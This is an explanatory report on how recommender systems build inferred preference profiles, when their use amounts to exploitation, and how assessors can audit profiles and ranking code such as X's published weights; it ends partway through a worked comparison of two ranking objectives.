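# Inferred preference profiles in recommender systems: how they steer people, the evidence of exploitation, and the safeguards tested

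## What has to be shown before profile use counts as exploitation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos, products or advertisements for each user. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Amazon, Spotify, Netflix and the dating app Tinder use these systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on how algorithmic feeds affect people's sense of who they are, describes the usual sequence. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user, scores each by the response it predicts, and adjusts the order, for instance so that a single account does not fill the screen.

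The scoring step multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds up the results. In a simplified formula that Brown takes from the researchers Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, a predicted like has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4, while the probability that the item is clickbait has a weight of −10. This total is the ranking objective. Most of its inputs are engagement, meaning measured activity such as watch time, clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

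An inferred profile is a compact record of what the system predicts a person will respond to, based on their behaviour rather than anything they have said about themselves. It is often just a list of numbers without labels such as "gardener" or "in debt". Past clicks and viewing matter most, compared with the histories of people who behaved similarly, but age, language, location and friendships can also be used. The resulting groups need not match any social category, and when they do, nobody may have planned it. In 2018, Black subscribers to Netflix complained that the service seemed to pick films for them by race. Brown treats this pattern as a side effect of optimising for engagement using whatever category predicted it.

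### Behaviour and preference

Suppose a person comes across a video of a car crash, watches it to the end and wishes they hadn't. Their behaviour is a completed view. Their stated preference is what they say when asked, perhaps by ticking cooking and local news in a survey. Their reflective preference is what they would endorse after thinking it over, which here is to see fewer crashes. Stated and reflective preferences often coincide, but a survey answer can be careless or self-flattering, and some people have no settled view until the question comes up. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who only realises she would rather paint after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in the law.

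A profile records that someone finished watching something, but not that they regretted it. Economists debated this gap between choice and preference long before feeds existed. Under the theory of revealed preference, a person who picks x when y was available prefers x to y. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that this approach presumes "both too little and too much": too little because there is other evidence about what people want, including what they tell us, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. Sen also noted that when a person later chooses differently, an observer has trouble telling inconsistency from a change of taste, a difficulty that matters for any system that follows someone for months.

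*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) raises the further objection that a choice can reflect a mistaken belief rather than a preference. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado cream, recording that Sam likes wasabi will lead to bad predictions about Sam's next meal. A misleading thumbnail causes the same error on a video platform, since the click reflects what the person expected to see. Defenders of revealed preference reply that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that defining preference as a pattern in choices removes a risky step of inference. Beck answers that removing this step helps little if the purpose depends on knowing people's beliefs. On that reasoning, a company can set the objection aside if it only wants to forecast clicks, but not if it defends its feed on the ground that it gives people what they want.

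Brown applies the argument to feeds with the example of a user who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on another. The same logged signal could have several explanations. The user may enjoy videos like the second and want more of them. The second video may only have been eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two, may think the second a waste of time and want more like the first, or may want something else altogether. The user may also have watched out of dislike, or not watched at all because a spouse had started talking.

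Brown concludes from this that current recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires by design. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this term for what people want to want, as when a smoker wishes to be free of the craving. Brown's argument does not fully support the conclusion. The twelve-second example shows that one signal can fit many preferences, but not how often behaviour and reflective preference diverge. Some behaviour, such as blocking an account or searching for a topic by name, also reveals much more about preferences than a pause in scrolling does.

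Brown cites a measurement from an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Many people evidently use their phones more than they would choose in advance. However, the result concerns total screen time, so it does not show which posts they would rather have missed.

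### Targeting, tailoring, persuasion, manipulation, exploitation

Targeting means using a profile to choose who sees a message. Tailoring means changing the message itself to suit the profile, as when a shop shows one customer a shoe on a forest trail and another customer the same shoe on a running track. Persuasion is an attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication, without force.

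Philosophers variously define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, pressure short of coercion, or trickery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) stays closest to trickery. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which one person deliberately and covertly steers another's decision by using a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Arguments and threats are both open in this sense, because their targets usually know what is happening. Lies are one means of manipulation, but temptation or guilt can also work if the target does not notice the strategy.

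Nudges, which change how options appear without removing any or altering their price, are the hard cases for this account. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels are open and help people think. They find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, since this relies on a bias diners are unaware of, but they add that a benefit may justify it. They are similarly cautious about the ride-hailing company Uber, whose app reminds drivers who try to log off how close they are to an earnings goal. The reminder relies on a known weakness, but many drivers probably recognize the tactic.

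Exploitation here means using a weakness revealed by a person's profile to get a response the person would not endorse on reflection. It overlaps with manipulation, but hidden influence that gets someone to exercise more is only manipulation if the person is glad of the result. Susser and colleagues argue that such influence still does harm, because it leaves people unable to understand their own conduct. Exploitation also doesn't have to be intentional, since a system that ranks by engagement can end up acting on a person's weakness without any employee having chosen it.

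The easiest case is a cooking fan who sees recipes. The system targets an interest rather than a weakness, and the person gets more of what they would have asked for, along with a little persuasion if some of the recipes promote a brand of pan. That judgement would have to change if the same person were recovering from an eating disorder, so the topic of the content alone cannot determine whether profile use is exploitation.

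Showing loan offers to a person in debt is harder to judge. Susser and colleagues say it is easy to imagine banks aiming advertisements for high-interest loans at the financially desperate, but they don't document the practice. An advertisement for a cheap loan that consolidates several expensive ones might help the same person, and the profile used to target both advertisements could be identical. Whether the targeting is exploitative depends on the price of the loan, whether the timing or wording plays on panic, and whether the borrower would stand by the decision with the terms laid out. In a comparable medical example, Susser and colleagues think a doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to manipulate anybody, but they would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisements that reach people with suspected depression only at the hours when they probably feel worst.

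A grieving person who lingers on one video about grief may be shown more, even if there is no advertiser or particular message behind them. This is hard to call manipulation if manipulation requires intent, unless the decision to rank by engagement counts as intent. It can still be exploitation if the profile reflects the grief, the videos hold the person's attention because of it, and the person would, on reflection, rather not see them. But many bereaved people want to hear from others who have lost someone, and watch time alone doesn't show whether an hour of viewing was comforting or distressing.

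### Influence that helps

A platform's own reviewer might object that every recommendation influences people and that much of this influence does them good. Any order of items does affect what people notice, even an order by date. Brown agrees that much of the influence is good, pointing out how much people have always relied on friends, guidebooks and ratings, and adds that feeds can teach people something about themselves. For example, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended a growing number of series, and Spotify a playlist, with lesbian or bisexual themes.

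Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a chatbot trained on averaged preferences serves majority tastes and fails everybody else, so leaving out personalisation is also a choice about whom to serve. The same is true of a feed ranked by overall popularity. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on the LaMP benchmark, though benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether people are glad of what they get. Gârbacea also concedes that personalisation brings real risks of psychological manipulation.

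Researchers have found experimental evidence of influence with a benign aim. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 529 people chose among instant coffees or hotels that matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote the explanation beside each item. Explanations that plainly disclosed sustainability information left choices essentially unchanged. The share of sustainable choices rose to 69 per cent when the model framed the same information persuasively, and to 67 per cent when it cited what other people choose.

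Halimeh and colleagues hold that this preserves autonomy because every option stayed available. Susser and colleagues, however, list framing and the pull of the crowd among the biases a manipulator can use. The two positions are compatible. An assessor ought to be attentive because the wording, rather than the information, influenced the participants' choices, but the participants picked products that suited them and were no less satisfied. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue more generally that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy and cannot deduce it from the tactic.

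### Four links

An assessor who wants to call a given use of a profile exploitation therefore has to establish four things.

1. **The profile captures something real about the person.** A feed is weak evidence of this. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of conservative religious content and concludes that she must behave like a conservative, when the cause is her address in Whitechapel, a London neighbourhood with many Muslim residents.
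2. **The profile changes what the person sees.** The comparison is with what the same person would have seen without it. A company may hold an accurate record and never rank by it. If a distressing video is so popular that it would have reached the bereaved viewer in any feed, the complaint concerns the video and not the profile.
3. **What the person sees changes what they think or do.** Somebody who was about to borrow anyway will see loan advertisements and then borrow, and the advertisements may have added nothing.
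4. **The change exploits the person.** There has to be a weakness, and a response that the person would not endorse on reflection. The coffee buyers changed their behaviour too.

Evidence for one link does not prove the next, and a much-discussed case shows how easily readers can assume otherwise. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, the company could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) observe in *Online Manipulation* that the company did not deny that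 it could use such insights to influence vulnerable users.

The evidence for each link is weak. The first link is supported by a company's description of its own abilities, with no test of its accuracy. The evidence on the second consists of an account of what advertisers could do, and a denial. No evidence shows whether any teenager bought or believed anything as a result, let alone something they would regret. Even so, the introduction to *Online Manipulation* presents as a discovery that Facebook allows advertisers to target teenagers in this way. A regulator would have had good reason to demand the advertising records, but the available evidence falls well short of showing exploitation.

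### Who profits

It also matters who gains, because that determines where to look for evidence. A platform funded by advertising gains when people stay, whatever they watch. The grief videos are an example, and the relevant evidence is the ranking objective and the company's own experiments with it. A paying advertiser or seller gains from a purchase. In the debt case, the lender profits from the loan and the platform from the fee, so an assessor has to find out which of them chose the audience.

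A political persuader wants a vote or a change of opinion. In 2016, the firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to build advertisements around voters' personality traits, which it inferred from social media use and online quizzes. The company made this claim to sell its services, and the claim bears on the first two links at most. Susser and colleagues still want a stricter standard for politics than for shopping, arguing that people may tolerate some outside influence over what they buy but have more at stake in making their own political decisions.

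*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a study of platforms and European competition rules, takes independent advice to the user as a benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives that can draw recommendations away from it. These include engagement and retention, sponsored recommendation, third-party persuasion, and the extraction of surplus from users. They also include public welfare and platform safety, so a departure from neutral advice is not suspect in itself. Franck and Peitz also warn that a platform's design may not reveal its objectives. Users often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because somebody paid, or because the platform prefers its own product. A person in debt who sees a loan offer at the top of the feed has this problem, as does an auditor who can see only the screen.

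## Finding out what the system has inferred about a person

An assessor has to find out what a profile contains before showing that it captures something real about a person. The contents depend on how the company builds the profile. Some companies store a row of numbers for each user. Others recompute the numbers at every visit, and a few now have a language model describe the user in plain English.

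### From logged events to a list of numbers

Every method starts from a log. When someone opens a video, the platform records the account, the video, the time and what the person did next. It may load more data when it assembles a feed. For example, the notes to the feed code published by X, formerly Twitter, list followed topics, IP address, mutual follows and previously served posts.

Engineers can allow for the gap between behaviour and preference. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone and turned each record into two numbers, preference and confidence. Preference is 1 if the person watched any of a programme and 0 if they didn't. Confidence is 1 + 40r, where r is the number of complete viewings, so watching 70 per cent of a programme once gives 29 and watching all of it twice gives 81.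 A programme the person never watched gets a confidence of only 1, because they may not have known it existed. Hu and colleagues point out that even a high confidence can mislead, because people watch a series they quite like every week but may watch their favourite film once.

Matrix factorisation turns these records into a profile. Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and most cells blank. The method finds a short list of numbers for every user and every item such that multiplying the two lists reproduces the filled cells, then uses the same multiplication to predict the blank ones:

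predicted response = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Here u is the user's list, or vector, and v is the item's. Engineers call such a list an embedding because it places the user or item in a space where closeness predicts a response. The list typically has 20 to 100 numbers (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, 2009). The system finds these numbers by minimising the sum of squared errors over the known responses, plus a penalty on large values that stops it from fitting noise.

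Their fuller version first subtracts general rating tendencies. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe rates everything 0.3 lower than other people, the starting estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. The user and item vectors account only for the difference between this estimate and Joe's actual rating. A high predicted score can therefore come mostly from an item's popularity, with very little inferred about the person.

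Nobody decides in advance what the dimensions of a vector mean. When Koren and colleagues plotted films from Netflix data, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. They worked this out afterwards by looking at the titles, and warn that some dimensions have no interpretation. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has no field called "distress" even if some combination of its numbers rises and falls with how much distressing material a user watches.

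### Three distressing videos

Take an invented system with two axes, cooking and distress, and a user at u = (0.6, 0.1). A distressing video with nothing about food in it has the vector v = (0, 1), so the predicted response is 0.1. The user watches to the end, which the system logs as 1. The prediction was too low by 0.9, and the system corrects it by moving the user's vector part of the way towards the video:

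u ← u + 0.3(1 − u · v)v

This is a simplified form of a rule that Koren and colleagues describe. Their version also adjusts the item's vector and applies the penalty on large values.

| Distress video watched to the end | Predicted response | Error | Added to distress | Distress afterwards | Cooking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
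| Third | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

After three distressing videos, the system infers a stronger preference for distress than for cooking, and a fourth distressing video would score 0.69, compared with 0.60 for a pure cooking video. The updates get smaller because the system's prediction error shrinks with each viewing.

A grieving user, a nurse preparing a talk, and someone who put the phone down and let the videos play would all end up at (0.6, 0.69). The axis name "distress" adds to the confusion because it describes the videos, not the viewer's state of mind.

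The profile changes this quickly because of the factor of 0.3. If the system instead took a plain average of everything watched, three distressing videos after 97 pure cooking videos would leave the profile barely changed, at (0.97, 0.03). An assessor therefore has to know the update rule before deciding whether one bad evening could have reshaped a profile.

### Profiles recomputed from recent actions

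A sequence model keeps the ordered list of a user's actions and recalculates the user's vector from it. It represents each action by the item's vector, often with the type of action and the time, then combines the actions, weighting each by how much it helps to predict the next one. If a model used only the last four videos, weighted equally, one cooking video and three distressing ones would give (0.25, 0.75), and four more cooking videos would bring the user to (1, 0). Working systems learn their weights from data and use a much longer history. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to analyse likes, replies and shares directly, and that the company has removed the features its engineers used to design by hand.

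Companies are extending these histories because it is profitable. *ECHO* (2026) describes a model for histories of 100,000 actions on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. In a seven-day test on 5 per cent of traffic, the model raised total time in the app by 0.24 per cent, and by 0.37 per cent in the app's Lite version, compared with a system that already used long histories. *KuaFu* (2026) reports a longer test on a shopping service. The company switched from profiles covering one year of behaviour, refreshed monthly, to profiles covering two years, refreshed weekly. The value of sales rose by 1.37 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 2.03) relative to a 5 per cent group that kept the old profiles for ten more months. The length of history, the refresh rate and the method of compression all changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

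Advertising systems use the same methods. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) describes a model in full use on TikTok Shop Ads that processes the user's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate advertisement. In *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), adding user embeddings to an existing advertising system raised the click rate by 2.13 per cent over seven days. People who had opted out had no identifier linking one request to the next, so the system could not track them in the same way.

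These tests show that long records help to predict clicks and purchases, but none of them measured whether people would recognise themselves in the resulting profiles. A vector computed for one request may disappear afterwards, so an assessor who wants to examine it later needs the log and the exact version of the model to run the calculation again. *ECHO* searches the history for actions relevant to the item it is scoring, so a fortnight of grief videos watched last year could affect the score of a new one.

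### Profiles written in ordinary words

A written profile seems to solve the assessor's problem, since anybody can read it. Google has tested such profiles on a commercial video platform with billions of users. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups the videos a person has watched, takes a few titles from each group, and has a language model name the interest and propose related ones. Grouping makes the profiles much more detailed. Given one person's titles in the order watched, the model produced only "bengali tv shows", but it named particular series when the same titles were grouped. A large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the examples used to train the much smaller Gemini Nano, which produced the profiles in the live test.

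Wang and colleagues surveyed thousands of users in the United States. Each participant saw three videos from one group in their own history and, if they remembered watching them, rated the group's label. More than 80 per cent said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71 per cent were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. In a second survey, 57 per cent preferred the written labels to topics from a conventional database, and another 20 per cent rated the two equally. The 80 per cent figure measures how well a label fits a few videos, so it doesn't establish that the whole profile fits the person. The survey also excluded videos that people had forgotten, which probably included some of their least deliberate viewing.

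The live experiment ran for over 30 days with equal traffic in each arm. Watch time rose by 0.04 per cent, the number of active users by 0.03 per cent and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04 per cent, all statistically significant. These effects are small, but on a platform of this size they add up to a lot of viewing. Videos found through the proposed new interests appeared 41 per cent less often than videos found through the summarised ones, but people who saw them were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues call the result a gain in "viewer value", which watch time alone cannot establish. Survey participants rated labels from videos grouped by meaning, whereas the live system grouped videos by how they looked and sounded, a method that had produced worse profiles in earlier tests. The survey's accuracy figure may therefore be too high for the profiles that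 went live.

*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compares written profiles with numerical ones at Comcast, the American cable and streaming company. The researchers used data from 10,000 users and a catalogue of about 240,000 films, programmes and sports items. They built each profile from the first 80 per cent of a user's history and tested predictions on the last 10 per cent. The simplest profile averaged the embeddings of everything the person had watched. The alternatives were a numerical profile that gave recent viewing its own average, a written summary of the whole history, and a pair of written summaries covering recent and overall viewing. The rest of the system stayed the same. The table shows the change, relative to the simple average, in the share of later viewing that appeared among the top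 ten recommendations.

| Viewers | Numerical, with recent viewing separate | One written summary | Two written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | +0.5% | −30.7% | −21.6% |
| Habitual (8,239) | +0.7% | −31.7% | −22.4% |
| Exploratory (1,761) | −7.4% | +18.7% | +14.3% |

Exploratory viewers are those whose later viewing contained nothing they had watched in the earlier period. The written profiles did significantly better for them among the top hundred recommendations, by 9.5 and 11.4 per cent, but the gains in the top ten could be due to chance. Sabouri and colleagues explain that a summary replaces individual titles with themes. This helps when a viewer is moving on to something new and hurts when a viewer keeps returning to the same shows.

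Written profiles also narrowed what the system recommended. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anybody's top ten fell by about 80 per cent, and the recommendations shifted towards popular titles. Sabouri and colleagues suspect that language models have more information about well-known titles, though they did not test this separately. The comparison was offline and left out methods that learn from similar users, so it doesn't show which profile would work best in a complete system. Still, it gives an assessor a reason not to assume that the readable profile is the more faithful one.

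The text also may not be what selects the items. Comcast's researchers converted each summary back into numbers before scoring anything. In Google's system, the text narrows the search to related videos, and an existing sequence model then picks among them using the user's embedding. A reviewer therefore has to examine the numerical profile even if nothing in the written one is troubling.

### What a profile reveals beyond taste

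A system that records only taste may still hold information about health, money or sexuality. The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They compressed a table of people and Likes to 100 numbers per person, much as a recommender does, using a close relative of matrix factorisation. From those numbers they predicted traits taken from the volunteers' profiles, tests and surveys, or assigned by raters from photographs.

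Given one random person from each group, the model could tell which was which 95 per cent of the time for Black and white Americans, 93 per cent for men and women, 88 per cent for gay and straight men, and 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans. For people whose parents had separated before they were 21 and people whose parents had not, the figure was 60 per cent. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Readers often mistake these figures for the share of people classified correctly.

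The difference matters most for rare traits. In the sample, 4.3 per cent of men counted as gay. Suppose a company chose a cut-off that classified 80 per cent of each group correctly, which is roughly consistent with the 88 per cent figure. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged men would be gay. The flag would usually be wrong about an individual, but the flagged group would contain gay men at more than three times the general rate, which may be enough for an advertiser who pays per thousand ads shown. The same arithmetic applies to any weakness that few users have.

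Avoiding obvious signals gives little protection. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and the model relied on popular, weakly informative Likes, such as those for Britney Spears. Personality was harder to predict than group membership. The correlation between predicted and measured openness to experience was 0.43, not far below the 0.50 between two sittings of the questionnaire. For satisfaction with life, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that Likes build up over a long period and so reveal little about passing moods. A claim that a platform can detect when someone is sad therefore needs separate evidence, from data that change as quickly as moods do.

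Income is another trait with commercial uses. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. That correlation accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in income, which is enough to help sort a large audience but too little to estimate one person's salary reliably.

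In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) used the public playlists of 739 people to predict 15 attributes. They measured accuracy by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Predictions of smoking scored 0.61, compared with 0.44 for random guessing, and predictions of alcohol use scored 0.59, compared with 0.31. These predictions were better than guessing but included many errors, and the sample was small, although the paper calls the threat "alarmingly accurate". *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers gender, age and occupation from the items a system recommends, so the recommendations themselves can expose part of a person's profile.

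Text that people write is a richer source. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews research in which language models inferred sensitive attributes from users' text and images, and notes that separate remarks in a chat history can together reveal something the user never expected to disclose. A service with access to both chats and clicks could combine them in one profile.

Companies sometimes treat embeddings as safe to share because people can't read them. Beková and Alves (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Encoded but Exposed*. They simulated an attacker who had the embeddings of films and books and matched them by similarity to public titles or separately written descriptions. With 1,000 films whose embeddings came from title and description, matching on titles ranked the correct film at or very near the top for all six language models tested. Books were harder to match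 when their embeddings came from descriptions alone. Removing names from the descriptions reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it, and it made the recommendations worse. The attacker has to know which language model produced the embeddings, but Beková and Alves could identify it from a short list of candidates.

This experiment recovered only titles, but it shows that someone can turn a supposedly unreadable viewing history back into a readable one and then infer traits from it as before. Beková and Alves also showed that recovered titles and a few known ratings can be used to identify individual users, and they cite earlier studies in which user embeddings leaked private attributes directly.

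### What an assessor can obtain

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and European regulators read this as including inferences. A separate right to transfer data to another service covers only what the person provided, so a download built for that purpose can omit the inferences. A reply of a hundred unlabelled numbers is also of little use. A better request covers the event log, any labels attached to the account, the date of the last update and the items that score highest for the user, which help explain the numbers.

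Many services display a list of interests in their settings, and Meta lets users edit one. Such a list is quick to check but may omit what an assessor is looking for. Google's system runs a classifier over each new written profile and reverts to an earlier version if it finds unsafe or sensitive text. This protects users from seeing an upsetting label but doesn't remove the viewing history or the embedding computed from it. If "bereavement" is missing from a displayed list, that is only weak evidence that the system has not inferred a bereavement.

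A reviewer with internal access can test a profile properly by recomputing it with selected events removed. In the worked example, deleting the three distressing videos returns the user to (0.6, 0.1). Hu and colleagues showed a quicker method for one family of models, which rewrites a predicted preference as a sum of contributions from each past action and so identifies the viewings behind a high score. A platform's own reviewer may already have the necessary access. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, regulators can require the largest platforms to provide data and explain how their recommender systems work.

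A reviewer can look for a sensitive trait by repeating Kosinski's method as an audit. Volunteers disclose the trait, and the reviewer trains a simple model to predict it from half of their embeddings, then tests on the other half whether the model beats guessing. Success means that the profile contains the information, though the ranking may not respond to it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a larger sample or a more flexible model might have found the signal. The audit also creates a sensitive data set, which the reviewer has to protect and eventually delete.

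### How profiles go wrong

A recommender system can easily record curiosity as interest. Wang and colleagues found that interests inferred from sporadic activity were among the main reasons users were dissatisfied with their written profiles, along with missing interests, outdated ones and repetition. Their system already discards groups with only a few videos. A minimum of five would have kept the three distressing videos in the worked example out of the profile, but somebody who can't stop watching upsetting news may watch five in half an hour. Raising the threshold further would begin to remove real interests that a person pursues only occasionally.

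A shared account can produce a profile that fits none of its users. If a cook at (0.9, 0.1) and a partner at (0.1, 0.9) watch equally on one account, a plain average gives (0.5, 0.5), a mild interest in both subjects that neither person has. Koren and colleagues noticed a related problem in film ratings, where an apparent change of taste may only mean that a different member of the household is now rating the films. Comparing the log by device and time of day can help separate the users. An assessor should do this before concluding anything about a vulnerable person, particularly if one of the viewers may be a child.

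Inferred interests also become outdated. If the user in the worked example goes back to watching only cooking videos, the cooking score rises from 0.6 to 0.72 and then 0.80, but the distress score stays at 0.69 indefinitely, because videos with no distress in them never change it. Skipping a distressing video, which is logged as 0, would lower the score to 0.48, but the system would have to show the user one first. The penalty on large values would also lower it, but slowly. If the penalty removed 3 per cent at each update, the distress score would take 23 more videos to halve.

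Platforms may even want old interests to return. In a live test, Google picked interests at random from the written profile, partly to bring back dormant ones, and Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage. It probably is for someone who used to enjoy pottery, but someone who watched videos about divorce last winter may not want to see more of them.

Wrong inferences can also do harm. Kosinski and colleagues recall an American retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and sent the women offers for the months ahead. They note that vouchers for maternity clothes could put an unmarried woman in danger from her family, even if the prediction was mistaken. A mistaken prediction would not meet the first condition of the test for exploitation, because the profile was wrong about her, but the company would still be responsible for a serious privacy failure.

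## Tracing the profile into rankings and advertisements

The second condition in the test for exploitation is that the profile changes what the person sees. Outsiders can trace this on X, which publishes the code behind For You, its main feed. On 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it uses in production. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, wants people to audit the ranking code and criticise it.

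### One request for a feed

When someone opens For You, X loads their recent activity and gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. The rest come from a search across the whole platform, which X describes in the notes to its May 2026 release. One neural network turns the person's details and history into an embedding u, another turns each post into an embedding v, and the search returns the posts with the highest u · v, the product that predicted responses in the cooking and distress example. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, adds that the user's embedding has a lasting part and a part based on recent activity, so deleting last night's viewing may not remove all of its influence.

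The search can matter more than the ranking that follows. In the worked example, the predicted response to a pure distress video rose from 0.10 to 0.69 after the user watched three. If the search kept only videos above 0.5, such a video would reach the ranking stage only after this rise. An auditor who checks only how the system ranks its candidates would miss the change.

X then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from accounts or with words they have muted. A model predicts how this particular viewer would respond to each remaining post. The May notes list fifteen possible actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. X combines them in a weighted sum. The main August weights, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports them, were:

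| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by private message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a given viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of people who already have. Many readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them the next day. The predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

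Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. The like and reply terms give A a score of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Post B has a 4 per cent chance of each, which gives 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so B ranks higher even though the viewer is less likely to like it. If the viewer also has a 0.3 per cent chance of marking B "not interested", B's score falls by 0.13 to 0.09, just below A's. The formula therefore raises posts that provoke argument but lowers those that people are likely to reject explicitly. Someone who dislikes a post but never presses the button contributes little to that penalty.

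X then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. X may lift one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place. It then selects 50 posts, runs final visibility checks and shows 35. The checks look for spam, malicious links, violent images and similar problems, with stricter rules for posts by strangers. A lawful video about grief would pass them even if the viewer were recently bereaved. Finally, X inserts advertisements, sometimes moving posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content.

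X can reuse scored candidates for three minutes, so an auditor who changes a test account's behaviour and refreshes straight away may wrongly conclude that the change had no effect. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a reviewer inside the company can alter one event in the history and recompute a single post's score. But the later adjustments depend on which other posts are present, so the reviewer has to rerun them on the whole set.

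The weights change often, so an assessor investigating a complaint from September needs September's weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's AI-assisted reading of X's release from early December 2026, reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". The "not interested" weight had changed four times since August. Mick also found labels for posts that solicit replies, with a note that X ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts. However, one switch is missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that the rule is in effect. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post.

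Even the full code can't show how X treated a particular person, because that also depends on the person's history and the model's predictions. X is testing a tool, Under the Hood, that gives some users a file about their own account. According to Antipov, the file covers labels that may have limited the visibility of their posts. This helps authors who suspect X of hiding their posts, but readers can't use it to find out why a distressing video appeared.

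### The same profile under two objectives

In a hypothetical example, a system has two videos left to rank for one person, a quarrel and a cooking lesson. It predicts that the person will finish the quarrel with probability 0.50 and comment on it with probability 0.10. For the lesson, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.02. It ranks the videos by watch + 5 × comment, where each term is the predicted probability. The platform could also ask a sample of viewers whether a video was worth their time, train a model on the answers, and add 2 × the predicted chance of a yes to the score.

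| | Watch | Comment | Worth my time | Watch + 5 × comment | With 2 × worth my time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

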